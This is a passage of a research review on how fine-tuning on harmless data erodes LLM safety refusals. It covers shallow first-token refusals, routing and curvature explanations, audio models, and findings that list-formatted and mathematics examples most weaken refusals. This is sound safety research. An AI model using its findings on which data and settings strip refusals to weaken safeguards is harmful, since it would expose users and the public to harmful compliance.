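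Yet five preregistered predictions about forgetting failed on new data. One was that changing the direction of random noise added during training would change the forgetting rate by 14.5 percentage points. The measured difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of −4.3 to 10.5, which excluded the prediction. In another case, a statistic for ranking facts by prediction error had a correlation of 0.639 in earlier data but only 0.075 on a new set of facts.

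The first-order model failed because real training moved the weights too far. For Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked it for changes of up to 0.08 along the chosen directions. Forgetting a fact took a change of about 1.4, or 18 times as much. The random variation between batches totaled about 0.77 over a 40-step run, so even a run that caused no forgetting left the checked region. They also prove that two training processes can behave identically inside such a region and still differ in how likely they are to cause forgetting outside it, so more precise measurements at the start would not have solved the problem.

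Early measurements were still useful for some facts. Su and Zhang compared each fact's distance from being forgotten with how much its response to nudges changed during a reference run. The distance was larger for 1,436 facts, a little under a third of those they could assess, and the model forgot none of these in any test run.

A refusal has a similar margin, the gap in log-probability between refusing and answering. In the toy model it is 5 − b, which starts at 3 and reaches zero when b is 5. If the software always picked the more likely response, as Qi and colleagues did token by token, the toy model would refuse every harmful prompt until b passed 5 and then answer them all. Training can therefore weaken refusals a lot before the harmful-compliance rate changes. The margin varies across real harmful prompts, so the measured rate would rise more gradually.

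How well Su and Zhang's results apply to refusals is uncertain. They studied facts and used plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights along the gradient of each batch, while Qi and colleagues used AdamW. When Su and Zhang tried Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps, so the formula may fail even sooner in ordinary fine-tuning.

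Because Adam and AdamW rescale each update, the raw inner product is also no longer quite the right quantity. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* tested a correction for this in a method that adjusts updates using only the sign of the inner product, and the correction made no difference. The method itself beat ordinary fine-tuning by a significant but modest margin, so the sign is somewhat useful in practice even with Adam.

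An inner product of zero does not guarantee that a refusal survives either. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* includes a proof that an update at right angles to the safety gradient can still raise the loss on refusals. The rise per step is at most ½Lh²‖g‖², where h is the step size, g is the gradient used in the update, and L limits how quickly the safety gradient can change. Halving the step size cuts this limit to a quarter, so the limit on the total rise is halved even with twice as many steps. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that many small updates can be safer than fewer large ones.

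### Forgetting, or a conflict with helpfulness?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for their results. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they are trained on something new. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to be useful makes it less likely to refuse.

Forgetting and tension overlap, because *MIXSD* defines forgetting so that any rise in the loss on refusals counts, whatever caused it. The two explanations make different predictions only if forgetting means damage that any large enough change to the weights could do, and tension means that helpful answers push specifically against refusals. If forgetting is the cause, the inner products should have mixed signs, and the damage should depend mainly on how far the weights move. If tension is the cause, the inner products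 should be negative on average from the first update.

| | Catastrophic forgetting | Helpfulness against harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Data that weakens refusals | Any data that moves the weights far enough | Mainly data with helpful answers |
| Random changes to the weights | Weaken refusals | Have no particular effect on refusals |
| Other abilities missing from the data | Decline as well | Can stay intact |
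| Training on more refusals | Has no particular effect on harmless requests | Causes over-refusal |

Kim and colleagues removed refusals with random noise, which supports the forgetting explanation because noise doesn't push a model towards helpfulness. Forgetting can also explain why the model often gives a fluent harmful answer rather than nonsense. If a model loses its refusals but keeps its ability to follow instructions, it will follow harmful ones too.

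Simple forgetting, though, doesn't explain why refusals are much more fragile than other abilities. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 5,000 examples, the Llama model lost many of its refusals but little of its MMLU score. A conflict between refusing and being helpful would explain this selective loss, and the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found is the same conflict in the other direction. But if this conflict were the whole explanation, ordinary helpful data should weaken refusals fairly consistently. It doesn't, since Kim and colleagues counted no unsafe responses after training on Orca, which is also a set of helpful answers.

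Both effects probably occur, in proportions that depend on the data and the training settings. The measured gradients are consistent with this, since they are more often negative than positive but change sign throughout training. Guo and colleagues list other proposed causes, including a few outlying examples and the curvature of the loss. These could explain why refusals are unusually fragile even if helpfulness plays no part.

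To separate the two accounts more cleanly, researchers could train two copies of a chat model on the same harmless prompts, one with helpful answers and one with responses that only repeat the prompt, until both copies' weights had moved equally far. If refusals fell about equally in both, the helpfulness of the answers would not be the main cause. If they fell much more in the copy trained on helpful answers, that would be good evidence of tension.

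## What changes inside the model when refusals are lost?

Researchers have proposed three explanations that are more specific than forgetting or a conflict with helpfulness about which part of the model changes. In the first-token account, safety training mostly changes the opening words of a response, so later training can remove refusals by disturbing only those words. In the routing account, the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but detecting one no longer leads to a refusal. In the curvature account, training first changes the weights in a direction that doesn't affect refusals, but its path then curves towards the weights that refusals depend on.

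### Refusals in the opening words

Chat models start their refusals in very few ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the HEx-PHI requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". (Three of these researchers had also worked on the 2023 fine-tuning study.)

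The opening words of a response largely determine the rest. The researchers took the base versions of both models, which have no safety training, and made every response start with a refusal phrase before the model wrote the rest. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
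| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When forced to begin with the longest refusal phrase, the base models were about as safe as the chat models, which fulfilled 0% and 2.1% of the requests without any forced opening. The base models had learned in pretraining that a text that starts by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal phrase likely at the start, because the model already tends to continue such an opening as a refusal.

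To test whether real chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired the same requests with harmful answers and ran each pair through a chat model and its base model. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every token of the answer and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The chat model was very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but once the answer had begun, it predicted the remaining tokens much as the base model did.

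Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of each later token given the ones before it. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, which looks like thorough safety training in any ordinary test. But further training that restores the first token's probability would undo the effect.

Both common methods of safety training tend to teach a model to refuse from the start, but not to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. In SFT, the example refusals start with the first word, because people don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what follows one.

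The KL divergence between a chat model and its base model reflects everything that post-training changed, including tone and layout, so some of the divergence at the start of a response may have nothing to do with refusing. The experiment with forced openings is better evidence that a few tokens can determine whether the model refuses.

### Why harmless examples would disturb the opening

Qi and colleagues found that large gradients at the opening tokens may explain how a chat model loses refusals within a few dozen updates, which the toy model with two weights couldn't explain. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, one for writing SQL queries and one for summarising chats (Samsum), and measured the gradient at each position in the response. At the start of training, the gradient was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

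The cause was that Llama 2 had learned to open its answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in the fine-tuning examples began directly with the query or the summary. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the first word of the query 0.001, the loss gradient on the logit of the query's first word has size 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. The loss therefore pushes strongly to change the model's choice of first word, even though the model would not refuse the request.

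This push could carry over to harmful requests, where the first word determines whether the model refuses or answers. The timing is consistent with this, since nearly all of the increase in harmful compliance came at the beginning, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest. After only 10 updates, the harmful-compliance rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the SQL data and to 22.1% with Samsum. Full runs of more than 600 updates ended at 14.9% and 25.5%.

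Qi and colleagues present this link as a hypothesis, and their follow-up experiments support only part of it. In one experiment, they kept the same loss function but used learning-rate warm-up, which starts with a very small learning rate and raises it over the first 10 updates.

| Training data | Ordinary SFT | SFT with warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| SQL queries | 15.4% | 3.3% |
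| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Warm-up removed most of the damage on the first two datasets without lowering task scores, which confirms that the first updates matter. But warm-up shrinks the changes from every token, so this result can't show that the opening tokens caused the damage. A loss designed to limit changes to the first five tokens is a more direct test. Without warm-up, that loss worked on the SQL data but left the rate at 23.1% on Samsum.

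The optimiser may also help explain the early damage. These runs used AdamW, which has little gradient history to average over in the first few updates, so most weights move by roughly the full learning rate whether their gradients are large or small. A large gradient on the opening tokens would then affect the direction of the first updates more than their size. Warm-up may help simply because it makes those updates small.

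In a different experiment, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further safety training to teach it to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. They used 256 harmful requests. About half the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, and they computed the loss only on the refusal. They also trained the model on its own answers to Alpaca prompts so that it would stay useful.

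This model kept its refusals much better. After ordinary SFT on Samsum, it fulfilled 2.1% of the harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the normal chat model. After SFT on the SQL data, the rates were 3.8% and 15.4%. Part of the benefit could come from the additional safety training itself, since the other half of the examples were plain refusals. In Guo and colleagues' runs, though, 256 plain refusals gave no such protection. The models and settings differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that the depth of the refusals matters more than their number.

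### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers of the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. For each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer uses the hidden states to compute an update, then adds it to them. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a final matrix to get the logits.

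In the routing account, earlier layers detect that a request is harmful, and later layers turn that detection into a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data breaks the second step but not the first. The evidence comes from four kinds of measurement, some much stronger than others.

The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its weights. For one weight matrix in one layer, Guo and colleagues computed the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of each of 100 refusals and averaged the products:

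F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

For a direction v of length 1 in the space of weights, vᵀFv is the average of (gᵢ · v)². It measures how sensitive the refusals' log-probabilities are to a small move along v. Each eigenvalue of F gives this sensitivity along its eigenvector, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

Suppose a block has two weights, and the gradients for two refusals are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The Fisher matrix then has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpness is 4.5, and the first weight's direction accounts for 90% of the diagonal's sum. In the exact version of the theory, moving a distance α along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of about ½λα². Moving the first weight by 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of about 0.0225, while moving the second by 0.1 gives about 0.0025.

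In the ordinary chat model, refusals were sensitive to fewer directions than science answers. The top direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to SciQ questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%.

Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals lowered the sharpness by a factor of roughly 100 across most of the network. Fine-tuning this safer model on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the sharpness again, but only in the last layers. It rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward output back into the hidden state. When a model trained on SciQ received the same fine-tuning, the sharpness of science answers in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

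Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow path through the last layers, which fine-tuning makes fragile. But the increase in sharpness they report may partly be another measure of the lost refusals. The Fisher matrix is built from squared gradients, and the gradient at the logits grows with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target token. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 99% to 96.7%, 1 − p rises from 0.010 to 0.033, and its square rises about 11-fold. A modest fall in the probability of refusing could therefore produce the whole increase in sharpness.

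The earlier hundredfold drop may have the same explanation. The 100 test refusals came from the data used for the extra safety training, so that training must have made them likely and their gradients small. The concentration in one direction could also arise because refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do, and similar texts have similar gradients.

A change in probability can't explain everything. On its own, it would tend to raise the sharpness in all layers, but in the middle layers the sharpness kept falling after fine-tuning. This suggests that something different happened near the output, although it doesn't show that the sharpness caused the loss of refusals.

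### Reading the layers and swapping them

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to see how the model's prediction forms from layer to layer. They took the hidden state after each layer, at the position where the model chooses its first response token, and applied the final rescaling and output matrix as if that layer were the last. They then calculated the refusal margin, which is the difference between the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens and the highest among a set of compliance tokens.

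In the safety-trained copy, the refusal tokens gained strength in the late layers and overtook the compliance tokens near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal tokens still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but they never overtook the compliance tokens, which rose earlier and higher.

This is reasonable evidence that the tendency to refuse had weakened relative to the tendency to answer but had not vanished. It is weaker evidence that the model still recognised harm, because the refusal tokens might rise in the same way on harmless prompts. Running both kinds of prompt through the fine-tuned model would show whether they do, but the published comparison covers only harmful prompts.

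The most striking figure comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one model into another and let the second model finish the computation. Guo and colleagues copied the state after a given layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, using the same prompt, and measured how much of the lost refusal margin returned:

effect = (m_patched − m_fine-tuned) / (m_safe − m_fine-tuned)

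Here m is the average margin at the output. An effect of 100% means the patch restored the whole margin. The effect grew with depth, reaching 96.9% at the last layer. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative.

The 96.9% effect does not prove that the last layer causes the switch from refusing to answering, although they read it that way. Only the final rescaling and the output matrix come between the last layer and the output. If fine-tuning had left those two unchanged, copying the safe model's last hidden state into the fine-tuned model would reproduce the safe model's logits exactly, and the effect would be 100% wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The missing 3.1% reflects changes to those final weights.

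The hidden state after the last layer contains the contributions of all earlier layers. If fine-tuning had changed all 32 layers by the same small amount, the effect of patching would still grow with depth, because a later patch carries over the contributions of more undamaged layers. The effect would still be near 100% at the last layer.

A large jump in the effect between the second-to-last layer and the last would mean that the last layer adds a lot of the damage, and Guo and colleagues do describe the effect as becoming dominant there. A more direct test would put the safe model's last-layer weights into the fine-tuned model and leave the other weights unchanged. If refusals came back, the damage would be in that layer. The test should also count refusals in complete responses, because the 96.9% describes only a difference between logits at the first token.

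### Opening with an apology

The fourth measurement requires no access to the model's internals. Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama models open every response with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The harmful-compliance rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the copy with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the copy with about 10,000.

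They argue that two words can't add any knowledge of safety, so the model must still have had it. They also cite how quickly a little retraining on refusals restores them. But the base models in the 2024 study had no safety training, and forcing them to begin with "I apologize" cut the rates at which they fulfilled requests from 68.6% and 85.4% to about 14%. So the recovery could come from what any language model learns about apologies. In fact, the copy with 256 extra examples still fulfilled more requests after its apology than those base models did, although the models and judges were different.

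The recovery of refusals after a forced apology supports the first-token account better than the routing account, because it shows that the opening words still strongly influence the response after fine-tuning. To show that the model recognises harm, the researchers would also have to force the apology onto harmless requests. If the model then answered those requests but still declined the harmful ones, it must be telling them apart.

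Both copies had started with a harmful-compliance rate of zero, but the apology restored nearly all refusals in one, while the other still complied with a third of the list. More safety training may have taught the model how to continue a refusal as well as start one. If so, refusals aren't always confined to the first few tokens.

### Audio models

In an audio language model, an encoder turns sound into hidden states, and a language model generates the response from them. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models with LoRA on harmless spoken questions. They kept the encoder frozen, so any change in refusals had to come from the language model.

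Training usually weakened refusals. After training on a random half of one question set, the harmful-compliance rate on spoken AdvBench requests rose from 7.7% to 18.3% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.2% to 12.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, but fell from 4.6% to 2.9% for Kimi-Audio.

In their audio study, Roh and colleagues used a refusal direction to examine the first two models' hidden states. The idea comes from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who argued that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls whether it refuses. At each layer, Roh and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests that the original model refused, subtracted the average for those it fulfilled, and scaled the result to length 1. The dot product of a hidden state with this direction gives the strength of the refusal signal.

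In the late layers, the signal collapsed after training on speech, and it fell furthest in the models that fulfilled the most harmful requests. The researchers also trained on written transcripts of the same questions, using a quarter of the set whose wording was closest to harmful requests:

| Model | Before | After training on speech | After training on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
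| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

In both models, the internal refusal signal changed along with the refusal behaviour. Training on text left the signal close to its original level in Audio Flamingo 3, but in Qwen2.5-Omni it weakened the signal more than training on speech did. The same questions therefore had opposite effects in the two models.

The direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is poorly supported, however, because the original model refused 519 of the 520 requests. One of the two averages therefore came from a single response, and the direction may reflect peculiarities of that request. The split for Audio Flamingo 3 was far better, at 480 to 40.

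Roh and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content and have only stopped refusing it. There is good evidence that the models have stopped refusing, but the claim that they still detect harm rests mainly on the frozen encoder, whose output was the same before and after training. An encoder can preserve the sound of a request without detecting whether the request is harmful. That detection would probably happen in the language model, where training did change the weights. The refusal direction isn't evidence that the models detect harm either, because it separates refused requests from fulfilled ones within a list that is entirely harmful.

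The same study has better evidence. Adding a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the damaged models' compliance rate on AdvBench close to zero. A model can follow that instruction selectively only if it can tell which requests are harmful. But a model that refused nearly everything would also have a low rate, so this test again needs harmless requests for comparison.

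Roh and colleagues contrast their audio models with text models, in which they claim fine-tuning destroys both detection and refusal. This contradicts the routing account, because Guo and colleagues studied text models and concluded that recognition survives. Neither side has measured recognition directly. Roh and colleagues base their claim about text models on earlier papers, including the 2023 fine-tuning study, which evaluated the models' responses without examining their hidden states.

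When the training data contained step-by-step reasoning, refusals weakened less on AdvBench and became more common on another test. The models sometimes began to comply with a harmful request, then switched to refusing while reasoning. The first-token account therefore need not hold for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because whether they refuse can be settled after the first few tokens.

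### How curvature could bend training towards refusals

The curvature account starts from the argument that if refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, training on an unrelated task should almost never move the weights much along them. In a model with n weights, a random direction has on average d/n of its squared length within any d chosen directions. With 10 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is about three billionths.

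Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false comfort, because training doesn't move in a straight line. They define an "alignment instability condition" with three parts:

- Refusals are sensitive to few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for refusals are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- Training starts out nearly at right angles to those directions. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions, the length of Pg is at most a small number ε.
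- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them. The length of F^½ P(∇g)g is at least γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

The third condition comes from following the path a little further than the one-step formula does. They treat training as a continuous movement against the gradient. After a time t, the change in the weights is

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g + terms of order t³

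The first term has almost no part in the sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term does, by the third condition, and it grows as t². After weighting by F^½, the drift into the sensitive directions is therefore at least about ½γt², minus a small term εt. The damage is half the square of the weighted drift, which makes it at least about γ²t⁴/8 while t is small. Doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the damage by 16. (The paper writes the result as proportional to λγ²t⁴, but F^½ in the definition of γ already includes the effect of λ.)

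Two weights are enough to see how this happens. Let a be a weight the task needs and s a weight that refusals depend on, both starting at zero, with a fine-tuning loss of

L(a, s) = −a + 0.2 × a × s

The gradient for s is 0.2a, which is zero at the start, so a developer who checked it before training would have found no conflict with refusals. The first step only raises a. Once a is positive, lowering s also lowers the loss, so training starts to lower s. At t = 1, s is about −0.1, and at t = 2 it is about −0.4. If the damage to refusals is ½s², it grows from 0.005 to 0.08 between those two times.

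An earlier proof set an upper limit on the damage from one training step at right angles to the safety gradient. Springer and colleagues give a lower limit on the damage over many steps, which they call inevitable under their conditions. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient only at the start is therefore not enough, and a method would have to track the sensitive directions throughout training.

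The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the starting model matches the ideal distribution of responses exactly, so that a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on its safety. Real chat models fulfil some harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the measured inner products between task and safety gradients were small but more often negative than positive. Springer and colleagues say that weaker assumptions would be enough. The theorem also assumes that training follows the gradient smoothly, while real fine-tuning uses noisy batches and AdamW. The result holds only up to some unspecified time t₀, which could cover a hundred updates or less than one.

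Their fourth-power explanation for sudden losses of refusals fits the timing poorly. Near zero, t⁴ is flatter than t² or t, so such damage should begin slowly and then speed up. In the runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of the increase in the harmful-compliance rate came in the first 10 of more than 600 updates, which looks more like a direct effect of the first gradients. The rate is a crude measure of timing, though, because refusals can weaken a lot before it changes.

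### What the curvature experiments tested

Springer and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, but neither measured how the path of training bends. In the first, they tested whether safe responses are especially sensitive to weight changes in a few directions. They computed gradients for 100 safe responses, used random projections to compress them to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix were much larger than the rest.

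Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because a matrix averaged from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, however many directions the refusals depend on. Guo and colleagues' comparison of refusals with science answers is more informative, because the science answers had the same limit and were still less concentrated.

In the second set, they fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each run. The score is ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the compressed change in the weights, so it measures how far the model moved in the directions that safe responses are sensitive to. A judging model rated responses to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. Three of the datasets were ordinary harmless data:

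| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

With LoRA, two of the three harmless datasets did not change the Llama model's harmfulness score, although the paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

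With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for most of the datasets that contained bad advice or harmful answers than for the harmless ones. This supports the idea that movement in sensitive directions accompanies lost refusals. But the overlap score didn't work for LoRA, and it missed an important harmless case. After full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems, the Qwen model scored 3.42, not far below its 3.78 after training on risky financial advice, even though the harmless datasets had much lower overlap.

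The score also requires the finished model's weights, so it can't warn a developer before training, although the paper suggests it could. A more serious problem for the theory is that the score depends only on where the weights ended up, so a model whose weights moved straight into the sensitive directions could get the same score as one whose weights curved into them. Measuring γ would distinguish the two cases, but Springer and colleagues say this would take too much computation. They also didn't track the damage over time, so the t² drift and the t⁴ damage both remain untested predictions.

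### Where the accounts agree, and how to separate them

The three accounts could all be true of one model, because one concerns positions in the response, another the layers of the network, and the third the path the weights take during training. For example, a few directions in the last layers might control the first token of a response, and the path of the weights might curve into those directions. Guo and colleagues' logit measurements all concern the first token, so they fit the first-token account as well as the one Guo and colleagues propose.

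All three also imply that refusals depend on something small, which would explain why they disappear while most other abilities survive. Kim and colleagues' experiment with random noise limits how small it can be. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect depends on the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues rather than on the largest one. The noise removed refusals before it did much harm to ordinary answers, which suggests that refusals are more sensitive overall, whether or not that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.

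The best-supported claim is that a response's opening words strongly influence whether the rest is harmful. It is less certain that refusals weaken because of training on harmless openings. Researchers could test this by leaving the first five response tokens out of the loss and training until the weights had moved as far as in an ordinary run. If refusals survived, training on the openings would be the cause. If refusals fell as much as in the ordinary run, the opening words would explain where a refusal is decided but not why harmless training removes it.

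The routing account still lacks evidence on whether the fine-tuned model encodes the difference between harmful and harmless requests. To test this, researchers could train a simple classifier to tell the two apart using the starting model's hidden states, then apply it to the fine-tuned model's. The harmless requests should include some with alarming words, such as those in XSTest, so that the classifier can't rely on vocabulary alone. If the classifier stayed accurate while the model answered the harmful requests, the model would have stopped refusing but still encoded the difference. If its accuracy fell to chance, and a new classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden states did no better, the routing account would be wrong for that model.

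If the curvature account is right, the rise in the loss on refusals should at first be roughly proportional to the fourth power of training time. Researchers could check this by training at a very low learning rate, recording the loss on a fixed set of refusals after each of the first updates, and plotting its rise against training time with both on logarithmic scales. The slope should be close to 4, whereas a slope of 2 would mean that training moved in the sensitive directions from the start, and a slope of 1 would mean that the starting model wasn't at the optimum the theorem assumes.

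## Which harmless examples lower refusals most?

If a training example's effect on refusals depends on how its gradient lines up with the refusals' gradients, some harmless examples should lower refusals more than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found large differences between kinds of example, and the kinds that lowered refusals more were quite ordinary.

### Lists and mathematics

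He et al. fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 100 examples, after using a keyword search to remove any with openly harmful content. GPT-3.5 scored the responses to the 520 AdvBench requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. The model's harmful compliance rate was 0% before fine-tuning. The figures are averages over five runs.

| 100 training examples | Harmful-compliance rate | Standard deviation |
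|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Alpaca, lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Alpaca, mathematics | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Alpaca, random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| GSM8K, random | 41.0% | 17.5 |

They also ranked the Alpaca examples by how much they expected each to lower refusals. Fine-tuning on the top 100 raised the rate to 66.5% or 71.0%, depending on the ranking, while the bottom 100 of one ranking left it at 3.8%. In one ranking, all the top examples were lists. In another, 45 of the top 100 asked for a list, and in a third, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions.

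Changing the format of the answers can be enough to lower refusals. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random sets as numbered or bulleted lists, keeping the same prompts and roughly the same content, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that training on lists makes the model less likely to start a response with an apology and more likely to start with the first item of a list, which fits the first-token account.

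AdvBench may exaggerate how much fine-tuning on lists lowers refusals, because many of its requests ask for instructions, a tutorial or an outline, which people usually write as lists. A model that has just learned to open with "1." may therefore be especially likely to answer them. Testing the same models on harmful requests for a letter or a speech would show how far the effect extends.

The mathematics result is harder to explain. Many of the Alpaca answers are only a number or a few words, so the opening tokens account for most of the loss, which might be why these examples lowered refusals so much. GSM8K solutions are much longer, and random sets of them lowered refusals somewhat less, though the results varied a lot across the five runs.

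A dataset isn't necessarily dangerous because it contains math word problems. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, GSM8K did far less damage to the same Llama 2 model than chat summaries did. Those experiments used a different list of harmful requests and different training settings from the study by He and colleagues, which also found that its most damaging GSM8K examples did far less harm in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20.

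Guo et al. found that Llama 3.1 fulfilled about 75% of harmful requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. He et al. used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, but Llama 2 fulfilled only 13.0% in these runs. Repeating a small dataset five times therefore can't fully explain the higher figure. The remaining possible explanations are the starting model, the list of requests and the judge.

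The damaging examples affected other models too. He and colleagues chose them using Llama-2-7b-Chat, then trained three more chat models on the same examples:

| Starting model | 100 random Alpaca examples | 100 examples ranked most damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 13.0% | 66.5% or 71.0% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 28.8% | 61.8% or 71.8% |
| Llama-3-8B chat model | 25.9% | 43.3% or 57.0% |
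| Gemma-7B chat model | 34.2% | 48.8% or 49.3% |

The gap between damaging and random examples is 54 to 58 points for the model used to choose the damaging ones, but only about 15 points for Gemma. So the risk depends partly on the examples and partly on the model being trained.

### Similarity to the safety training

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*: refusals are weaker when the later task data resembles the safety data that originally taught the model to refuse.

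Most companies don't publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues trained their own chat models from Llama 2 base models. They used 52,000 general conversations and a set of harmful prompts paired with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each later task, they chose the safety examples most similar to the task data, the least similar, or a random selection. They measured similarity by comparing a model's hidden states at the end of each response.

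They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or Samsum and tested them on HEx-PHI, with a moderation model as the judge. These are the harmful-compliance rates for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After Samsum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
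| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All, about 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest rate at each size, but the effect is small. With 5,000 examples, choosing the least similar ones instead of the most similar lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by 5 points, or about 15 responses on a list of about 300 requests. Fine-tuning itself raised the rate by more than 30 points. Less similar data also didn't always do better, since 1,000 random examples gave a higher rate after Alpaca than the 1,000 most similar ones.

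The largest reduction, 10.33 points, comes from the 13-billion-parameter model after training on Samsum. Its rate was 80.3% with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and 70.0% with the least similar. But the average rate was already lower with the less similar examples before the models saw any task data, at 10.3% compared with 16.7%. Fine-tuning added about 60 points to the lower rate and 64 to the higher one, so most of the final gap may be unrelated to how well the refusals lasted.

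The amount of safety data mattered more. Using the full set instead of the 5,000 least similar examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate by another 7 points after Alpaca and 6 after Samsum, even though the full set includes the more similar examples. A company that deleted safety examples because they resembled its customers' data would probably make its model less safe overall.

The 2024 rankings compared gradients rather than hidden states, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that examples whose gradients resembled those of safe responses did the least damage. Two examples can have similar hidden states because they share a topic or a format, even if one trains the model to answer and the other to refuse. Gradients show whether an update will strengthen or weaken a refusal, which neither similar hidden states nor a large K can show.

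Hsiung and colleagues also found some support for the finding about lists. After training on 100 list examples that were similar to one another, the models that had been trained on 5,000 safety examples fulfilled 72% to 74% of harmful requests, far more than after training on the much larger Alpaca set. Training on similar examples may have much the same effect as training repeatedly on a small dataset.

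### Scoring single examples

Hsiung and colleagues compare whole datasets, but a developer might want to know which individual examples are risky. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each example a risk score based on the weight changes it would cause.

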